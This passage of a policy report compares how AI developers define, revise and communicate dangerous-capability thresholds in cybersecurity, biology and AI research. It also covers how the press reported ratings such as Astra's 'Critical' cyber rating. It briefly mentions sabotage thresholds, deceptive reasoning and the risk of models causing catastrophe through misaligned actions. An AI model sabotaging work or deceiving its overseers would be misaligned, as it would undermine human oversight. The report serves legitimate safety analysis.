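| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | No successes | OpenAI's High |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 finished runs | OpenAI's Critical |
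| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 | OpenAI's Critical |

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 are newer than Mythos Preview, so OpenAI would probably rate them at least High. It is harder to say whether it would rate them Critical. By early December, the institute had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, but it plans to test other companies' models on it too.

The same gap affects Google's newest Gemini models. A Gemini model that reached Google's one cyber threshold might be rated High or Critical at OpenAI, because that threshold does not distinguish models that assist attackers from models that work alone, or hardened targets from others.

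Without its safeguards, Astra would probably reach Google's threshold, since it can do the work of a skilled attacker for a few hundred dollars. But Google would have to estimate how many people would misuse the model, whom they would attack and how much damage they would do. Another company could make different estimates even if both accepted every result from Zero Energy.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, Astra's rating would also depend on its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including programs that screen conversations, and judged that together they were good enough for release. Meta could rate Astra Critical only if it concluded that they were not.

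### The same comparison in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biology threshold, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new ones. OpenAI would probably rate Opus 5.5 High, because its definition of High is close to Anthropic's lower threshold and it measures uplift against a 2021 baseline, which makes substantial uplift easier to show.

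Google's rating of Opus 5.5 would depend on whether it considered the possible harm severe or only "significant". Anthropic refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which sounds severe enough, but Google doesn't define these terms, so its rating is uncertain.

Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.2 is harder to convert to OpenAI's scale. A model that enabled a specialist to develop a dangerous new threat, but could not replace the specialist, might be rated Critical at OpenAI yet stay below Anthropic's higher threshold.

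OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that can make a known, regulated biological threat without human help, which Anthropic would not count as a new weapon. A model that could replace the specialist for the team of recent PhDs in Anthropic's threshold would very probably enable an expert to develop a new threat. Anthropic's threshold therefore looks narrower than OpenAI's Critical, and OpenAI might still rate a model Critical if it falls short of Anthropic's threshold.

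The tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggest where OpenAI is unsure of its own ratings. The card has separate sections of tests for High and Critical capability in biology, but it lists only Critical tests in cybersecurity and only High tests in AI self-improvement. Presumably OpenAI no longer doubts that its models are at least High in cybersecurity, and sees no need yet to test whether they can fully automate AI research.

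Outsiders can do less to settle such questions in biology than in cybersecurity. They can test what a model knows or how much it helps people with harmless laboratory work, but they then have to judge what the result would mean for a real weapon. Companies with different thresholds may also look for different things in the same result.

### How the thresholds changed

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI graded models before and after safeguards, and could release only those that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025 the company reduced the levels to High and Critical. Its stated reason, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was that two levels would correspond more clearly to specific commitments.

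Suppose a model scored High before safeguards and Medium after them. In 2024, OpenAI could have released it with a final score of Medium. Since April 2025, OpenAI would release the same model, with the same safeguards, as High. A reader comparing the two labels might think the danger had grown, even though it was the same. A model just below High would go from Medium to having no level, so a reader might think its danger had shrunk.

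The 2025 revision also changed which abilities could receive a rating. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and chose to handle it through its rules for model behaviour and its work against misuse. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a research topic, as did a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. An unusually persuasive model could therefore have lost its persuasion rating even if it remained just as persuasive.

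Google added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated for the change, explains that the new levels help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. A model that could help with a chemical attack of "significant" but not severe scale would previously have reached no level but now reaches a tracked one. The addition did not change any model's result in cybersecurity, where Google has no tracked level.

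*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because Google must now assess and reduce some risks before they become severe. However, it calls the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness notably vague. An older version of the framework had exploratory Critical Capability Levels for models that began to reason deceptively. A model with similar abilities might now reach only a tracked level, which sounds milder than a "critical" one.

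#### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic made a larger change to its threshold for AI research in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, the company replaced that threshold with one for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

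A model close to the old threshold would probably be well short of the new one, because automating junior work is much easier than doubling the pace of a whole field. Critics could reasonably see this as moving the threshold when a model came near it. Anthropic gave a broader reason for the rewrite, arguing that the total danger depends on every developer and that the world might be less safe if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections. It also kept a version of the old precaution in its separate threshold for sabotage, under which developers should argue that their models will not carry out sabotage, even if those models have only a moderate ability to work alone.

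In April, version 3.1 clarified what doubling meant. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could refer either to the overall pace of AI progress or to the productivity of individual researchers. Anthropic said that it meant the overall pace and that the edit did not significantly change the policy.

The two readings can give different answers because AI progress also depends on computing power. Suppose, as a simplification, that the pace of progress equals the square root of researchers' productivity multiplied by the square root of computing power. If AI doubled productivity while computing power stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. That would meet the threshold on the productivity reading but not under version 3.1, which would require productivity to quadruple. For a reader who had applied the productivity reading to the February wording,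 a model that doubled productivity would have gone from meeting the threshold to falling short of it.

#### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

In May 2026, version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February text covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. It referred to weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for scarce experts throughout the process. Anthropic says it changed the wording to match more closely the threat it was worried about.

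The new text requires a model to give more help. A model that sped up an expert team's work but could not replace a missing specialist might have crossed the February threshold, but would not cross the May one. However, the policy also came to cover less severe harm. By the July edition, a weapon with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 was enough. A model that could replace the specialist for a weapon on that scale would cross the July threshold but would not have crossed the February one.

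Anthropic considers the May change a clarification. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company says its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would still hold under the new wording. This claim is easy to accept for arguments showing that a model could not give significant help to anyone, since such a model could hardly replace a specialist. It is less obvious for arguments that relied on the weapon being less destructive than the February text required. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

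Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 after the change and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion does not show whether the model could "significantly help" an expert-backed team, which was the test under the February wording.

### When the baseline moves

A rating can also change while the model and the definition stay the same, if the framework compares the model with a baseline that moves as rivals improve. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario works this way.

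Suppose that in March only one model in the world can guide a moderately skilled attacker through such a scenario, and its developer rates it Critical by Meta's definition. By December, anyone can download another model that does the same. The first model no longer uniquely enables the scenario, so it could lose its rating even though its capabilities haven't changed.

This could happen within a year. In evaluations from 2025, the AI Security Institute found that in cybersecurity, open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. More recent results show a smaller gap. The institute warns that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability, such as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

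Developers have a good argument for counting what rivals' models can do. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, keeping a second one off the market prevents little harm and deprives legitimate users of it. But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each model makes attackers 10% more successful than the best model before it. Each company can truthfully report a small increase, but together they have multiplied attackers' success by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

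OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their ratings by fixing the baseline at a past year. But OpenAI may still relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A model rated Critical would keep that rating after such an adjustment, but OpenAI would require less protection for it than before.

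Fixing the year does not help with OpenAI's cyber threshold, because what counts as a hardened system changes as defenders improve. Zero Energy ran software from before September 2026. If software makers repair the flaws that Astra and similar models find, the same saved copy of Astra might fail against a hardened network in 2028. It would then no longer meet the definition of Critical, though it would be just as dangerous to a hospital that had not installed the repairs.

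## What do phrases such as "cannot rule out" mean, and how do readers take them?

Developers are often unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, and they express this doubt in stock phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "meaningful uplift", rarely with a number. Some of these phrases describe the model, while others describe only what the developer knows about it.

### Four phrases and what would disprove them

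On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This is a claim about OpenAI's evidence. It would have been false only if OpenAI already had results good enough to exclude a Critical rating, so Astra could have turned out to be well below Critical without making the statement false.

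The phrase also fits a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that its model is Critical. It runs a test that a Critical model would pass 90% of the time and a weaker model 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is Critical rises to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. Passing a second, independent test of the same kind would raise it to 50%, and passing a third would raise it to 75%. The developer could truthfully write "cannot rule out" after each test.

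Whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" depends on how much help counts as meaningful. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had an expert assess whether releasing Opus 4 would "meaningfully uplift experts" in developing new biological threats. Anthropic set no fixed threshold for this assessment. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place, but no more than an earlier model that was far from the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts "to a substantially concerning degree". A trial could disprove that conclusion only if Anthropic had decided beforehand how much help would be substantially concerning.

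"Sufficiently minimize" describes the risk left after safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Minimising a risk ordinarily means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" weakens this to "small enough", and OpenAI decides what is enough. A single jailbreak would not disprove the claim, because OpenAI could reply that its other safeguards would have stopped any serious harm. An attack that killed thousands of people would be strong evidence against it, but would come too late to be useful. A forum post about an earlier release, *ChatGPT Agent*, similarly calls a claim to have met OpenAI's standard for High security "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

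Of these phrases, "very low" comes closest to a probability. Anthropic used it in an October 2025 risk report, separate from its system cards, for the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. Such a claim would take a long time to check by experience. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the true risk were 1% a year, and still about 60% if it were 5%. Ten years without one would therefore do little to show which figure was right, so readers have to judge the argument behind the phrase.

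### How the news reported Astra

OpenAI called its August evaluations preliminary and included the definition of Critical in the same post, so journalists could report the claim accurately. The first report, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), quoted "cannot rule out" in its opening sentence and described what OpenAI had done in its headline.

Other headlines from 7 to 10 August varied in how certain they sounded. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) and the news agency ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) both used "may". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* was the most cautious, and the article said that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

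*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quoted OpenAI's phrase accurately but later described "a model nearing the Critical line". "Nearing" suggests that Astra had not reached the threshold, whereas OpenAI's wording left open the possibility that it had.

Two outlets dropped the doubt from their most prominent lines. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) contradicted its own summary, which correctly used "cannot rule out". Park (2026) wrote under the headline *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that tests had found Astra "crossed into" Critical capabilities. The site describes Park as a "Forkast mind", which suggests that Park is an AI. Seven reports are too few to show how common each reading was, but they show that people and machines could take quite different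 claims from the same short post.

OpenAI's own wording also became more definite. On 18 August, it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, which sounds more like a positive finding than "cannot rule out". On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Someone could in principle disprove this claim by showing that Astra cannot do what the definition requires. SecurityWeek's headline the next day, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026), meant almost the same as iClarified's "Hits", but by then OpenAI had made the finding.

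iClarified could argue that events proved it right. But on 8 August nobody outside OpenAI had good grounds to know how the tests would end, and OpenAI had not reached a conclusion. A reader who believed the early headline would also have missed the importance of the September announcement, which changed an open question into a rating.

### Precautionary designations

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it cannot show that a model is below a threshold and so treats the model as having crossed it. The best-known early case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, was still investigating, and might return to ASL-2 safeguards if it found them sufficient.

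Anthropic acted early because it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely required them, and because it expected to need practice in running them. After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection even if it had not yet found this necessary. The ASL-3 label therefore partly reflected a plan that Anthropic made before it had finished testing Opus 4.

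The test results were also unclear. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) explains that Anthropic's system card used one standard for ruling a dangerous ability in and another for ruling it out, with uncertainty in between. In a trial on acquiring biological weapons, people without the model scored 25% and people using Opus 4 scored 63%, according to *Primers • Claude 4*. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk.

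Both scores had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes, the uplift could have been as small as 1.3 times (50 ÷ 38) or as large as 6.3 times (76 ÷ 12). Combining the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, but the true figure could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

Other tests in Anthropic's card gave mixed results. Opus 4 did much better than Claude Sonnet 4 on one long virology task, scoring 0.83 against 0.55. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and far below the threshold of 27. It also could not design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. A reader could use these results to argue for or against ASL-3, and "cannot rule out" should mean roughly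 that the evidence is mixed in this way.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that this was OpenAI's first High rating in any area. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give novices the help that defines High.

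Much of OpenAI's reasoning was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to High even if none looked important alone. In June, the company had still placed its o3 model below High, according to BGR.

ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models at solving virology problems. It was the best of OpenAI's models at correcting laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median expert. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could waste months of a partly trained person's work.

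*Risky Business*, by the biosecurity organisation NTI, praised OpenAI for choosing the High label without definitive evidence of risk. This seems right, because nobody can safely test the threat in full. But it also makes the label less informative about what the model can do.

### Why "treated as High" differs from "shown to be High"

A cautious developer should add safeguards well before it believes that a model is probably dangerous. Suppose strong safeguards cost $20 million in delays and blocked legitimate work, and releasing a truly High model without them would cause an expected loss of $1 billion. If the safeguards would prevent nearly all of that loss, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds about 2% ($20 million ÷ $1 billion). At that threshold, a developer could sensibly treat fifty models as High when only one of them was.

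A customer can therefore rely on "treated as High" to know which safeguards to expect. A biosecurity official estimating how many people could now make a weapon would need a claim about ability, such as "shown to be High". The difference also affects anyone charting AI progress. In July 2025, OpenAI stopped being confident that its models were below High in biology, but the models may have crossed the threshold earlier, later or not at all.

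News reports often missed the difference between a possible ability and a confirmed one. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) states the dangerous ability as fact in its headline, but quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who couldn't say "for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (Semafor, 2025) uses "raises" in its headline but "might raise" in its first sentence. The journalists were not wholly to blame, because Barak had also written that "the risk is very real". A risk can be real even when the ability is uncertain, but that is hard to convey in a headline.

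One attentive reader, commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. Anthropic stated the uncertainty clearly, but readers needed to know that ASL-3 refers to a level of safeguards to understand the statement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) blurs the distinction by using "reaches" for both a finding in cybersecurity and a precaution in biology. Its summary of ratings states that Astra "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Soon afterwards, the card says that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology, and that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

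OpenAI was cautious in rating Astra's biology capabilities. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High, but two of those three may no longer distinguish well between models. Astra scored 63% on one of the two, a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. It passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI does this because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The 90% is therefore an upper bound on Astra's ability, and a reader who took it as an ordinary score would overestimate what OpenAI had measured.

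OpenAI repeated the "definitive evidence" sentence in the system card for its next major model, *GPT-5*. More than a year after ChatGPT Agent, the company was still treating its newest model as High in biology as a precaution, whereas its doubt about Astra's cyber rating lasted less than four weeks. Precautionary designations can evidently last a long time when decisive tests are difficult.

### What people take probability words to mean

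Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, learned in 1951 that people interpret vague probability words very differently. His colleagues had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent privately put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official who had read the estimate took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. As he recalled in a 1964 essay, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

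This was an anecdote about a small group rather than an experiment, but it showed that the writers had agreed on the words without agreeing on the danger, which a survey of readers would have missed. The same could happen when several people at an AI company approve "cannot rule out" or "very low".

David Budescu and colleagues later tested readers on sentences from the reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In a 2009 experiment, 223 volunteers tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their political views and their beliefs about climate change.

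Letting some of the volunteers consult the panel's table of words and numbers did not solve the problem. Printing the numerical range beside the word in the sentence helped much more. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the panel's meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. This suggests that an AI developer would gain little by defining its terms only in a separate framework, though the size of the effect may differ.

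How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, describes two such effects. People read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. Among equally common events, they read it as higher when the consequences are more severe. A catastrophe caused with AI would be both severe and, so far, unprecedented, so one effect could raise readers' estimates and the other lower them, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger.

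Readers who ask a chatbot to explain a system card may get a different reading of its probability words than a person would give. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports tests of 19 language models on 11 probability expressions, with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models tended to give higher numbers than people did. Their answers varied most for "possible", which is probably the ordinary probability word closest to "cannot rule out". Kent wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds analysts could not estimate.

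### Fixed tables of words and numbers

The climate panel and the US intelligence agencies deal with this problem by giving each probability word a fixed range. The agencies' ranges are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for analysts.

| Term | Climate panel | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (panel); almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
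| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (panel); roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (panel); almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The climate panel's ranges overlap, so something "very likely" is also "likely", while ICD 203 divides the scale into separate bands. Readers need to know which table applies, because an event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale but "very unlikely" under ICD 203.

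According to Samadi, Meta's report on Muse Spark, a 2026 model, states that the model's chemistry and biology capability "likely" reached a high-risk category before safeguards. "Likely" would mean at least 66% in the climate panel's terms and 55% to 80% under ICD 203, though Meta doesn't have to follow either table. Either way, "likely" is more informative than "cannot rule out", which would still be true if the probability were 5%.

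"Cannot rule out" doesn't appear in either table, and adding it would not help much, because the phrase mainly concerns the quality of the evidence, which ICD 203 treats separately from likelihood. Under the directive, analysts state how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement in separate sentences. An AI developer following this practice might write that a model is "unlikely" to be Critical, then add in a second sentence that it has low confidence in this judgement because it has run only two tests.

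### Warning labels and colours

Experiments on how people interpret the severity labels in frontier AI system cards are hard to find, and there may be none. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of warning, such as safety signs. Studies by Michael Wogalter and others have generally found that people see "danger" as more serious than "warning" or "caution", but often see little difference between the other two.

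Colours have a similar limitation. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that red significantly increases perceived risk across several cultures. Orange and yellow come next, but people often struggle to tell which signals the greater danger. A traffic-light scale such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's avoids this problem because it uses yellow without orange.

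A label can also cause alarm if people misunderstand what it means. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its category for things that cause cancer in people. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) attributes much of the resulting alarm to a failure to explain that the category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. Tobacco smoking is also in Group 1, though it is far more dangerous than eating processed meat. OpenAI's "Critical" label also leaves out likelihood, so readers could misunderstand it in a similar way.

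Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public, either a full report on a proposed AI system or a short card with its risks, benefits and legal risk level. Participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The experiment compared whole documents, so it cannot show how much a single word such as "High" changed anyone's view of the danger.

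Bogucka and colleagues also describe earlier work by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of cards describing AI models. People found the shorter version easier to understand, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

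## Does the language make the danger sound greater or smaller than the evidence shows?

How alarming or calm a description of an AI model sounds doesn't establish whether it is accurate. To show that a developer overstated or understated a danger, a critic needs to compare the original, dated claim with a later or independent measure of the same thing and show how far apart they are. Without that measure, a critic who calls the claim "hype" or a "whitewash" is mostly expressing an opinion of the company.

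A claim about what a model can do needs to be based on tests of its capabilities. The absence of a disaster is poor evidence of those capabilities, because the developer may have kept the model away from people who would have used it to cause one. A claim that little risk remains needs evidence about the safeguards, such as the results of an outsider's attempts to get past them.

Warnings about what might happen are harder to judge because one false alarm does not refute them. If a developer gives ten unrelated warnings, each with a 20% chance of coming true, about eight should be false alarms. Critics also need to separate a company's words from the headlines. For example, iClarified, not OpenAI, claimed in an August 2026 headline that Astra "Hits" the Critical threshold.

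### GPT-2, the model "too dangerous to release"

The best-known early accusation that a developer exaggerated a model's danger concerns GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first. It said people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or produce spam, and it called the decision an experiment. Many journalists shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

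OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already built their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

GPT-2 is an unusually fair test because anyone could download the full model after November 2019, so safeguards can't explain a lack of harm. No known catastrophe followed, so this model was less dangerous than OpenAI's announcement suggested, and far less dangerous than the headlines suggested. The announcement seems more accurate as a warning about the technology, since people later used much stronger models for the fake articles and impersonation it described.

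### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made much more specific claims when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "a watershed moment for security" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had already found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws.

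Anthropic's announcement of Mythos caused an "industrywide panic", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*. Sceptics soon suspected that the announcement was marketing. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, compared announcements of models too dangerous to release to catnip for the technology press. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected to the alarm in newspapers, including a New York Times column that had postponed discussing the war with Iran to write about the model. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

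These critics were really disputing several claims, and the evidence differs for each.

#### Was the model a large advance?

In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability to build complete attacks worried the company more than the ability to find flaws. Schneier's objection concerns finding flaws, so he could be right without undermining Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model.

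TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* mentions other, unnamed critics who credited heavy computing and clever workflows rather than the model. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute count against this explanation. The institute gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same maximum budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for its simulated company network, and Mythos Preview got further. More computing did help, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

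The advance was real, though Anthropic's lead was short. GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well in the institute's tests, and by December OpenAI's models were taking over a hardened network for a few hundred dollars. "Watershed" is a vague word, but judging by the following eight months, it was not much of an exaggeration.

#### Were the flaws as severe as Anthropic said?

Anthropic's severity ratings fell when people checked them. At the model's launch, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of its vulnerability reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. If that rate held, Carlini and colleagues wrote, the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

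By late May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. More than 90% were real, but Anthropic reported that only 1,094, or 62.4%, were high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would keep that rating.

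Only 62.4% of the flaws that the model rated in the top two severity levels stayed there after review, so its count of severe flaws was about 1.6 times too high. The 89% from the launch sample isn't directly comparable, because it measured exact agreement between the model's ratings and the reviewers'. That sample may also have been unusual, since Anthropic sent its most severe findings to reviewers first. But a reader who took 89% as the reliability of the ratings would have expected far fewer corrections. The claim of "thousands" of severe flaws still looks right after the correction.

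Two of the examples that Anthropic described at length were also less severe than its language suggested. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It would probably score 7.5 (High) under CVSS version 3.1. Anthropic said the other, a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, was not critical. A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much worse. It gave full control to anyone who could reach the vulnerable service over a network, and would probably score 9.8.

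Anthropic was more careful in describing cost. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and that all thousand runs cost just under $20,000.

#### Could anyone check?

Schneier's strongest complaint is that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. At launch, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe the others. It admitted that some of its claims were hard to verify. As a partial remedy, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from its private reports, so that people could later check that the reports had not been altered. The hashes can prove that the reports existed in April, but not that the flaws in them were severe.

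Most of the findings were still private in May. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), about 7% of the 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in their own software. Outsiders had even less access to those.

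### Biology warnings and the trial with 153 novices

Developers' warnings about biology can be compared with an independent study from the same period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in July. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices in a laboratory between June and August 2025.

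Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Opus 4 from the beginning and GPT-5, which OpenAI also treated as High, for the last two weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous questions. Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which supplies to request.

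The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The researchers found signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

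The result is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models had made novices capable of building viruses. In Anthropic's test of acquiring biological weapons, which participants did without a laboratory, Opus 4 had provided an uplift of 2.53 times. Experts and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the models, predicting that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Since independent specialists made a similar mistake, there is less need to explain the companies' claims as deliberate exaggeration.

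OpenAI and Anthropic had made weaker claims, however. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Both statements are consistent with the trial. The headlines saying that ChatGPT Agent "has the ability" to help make weapons are less consistent with it.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time, by the researchers' calculation. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large uplift, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

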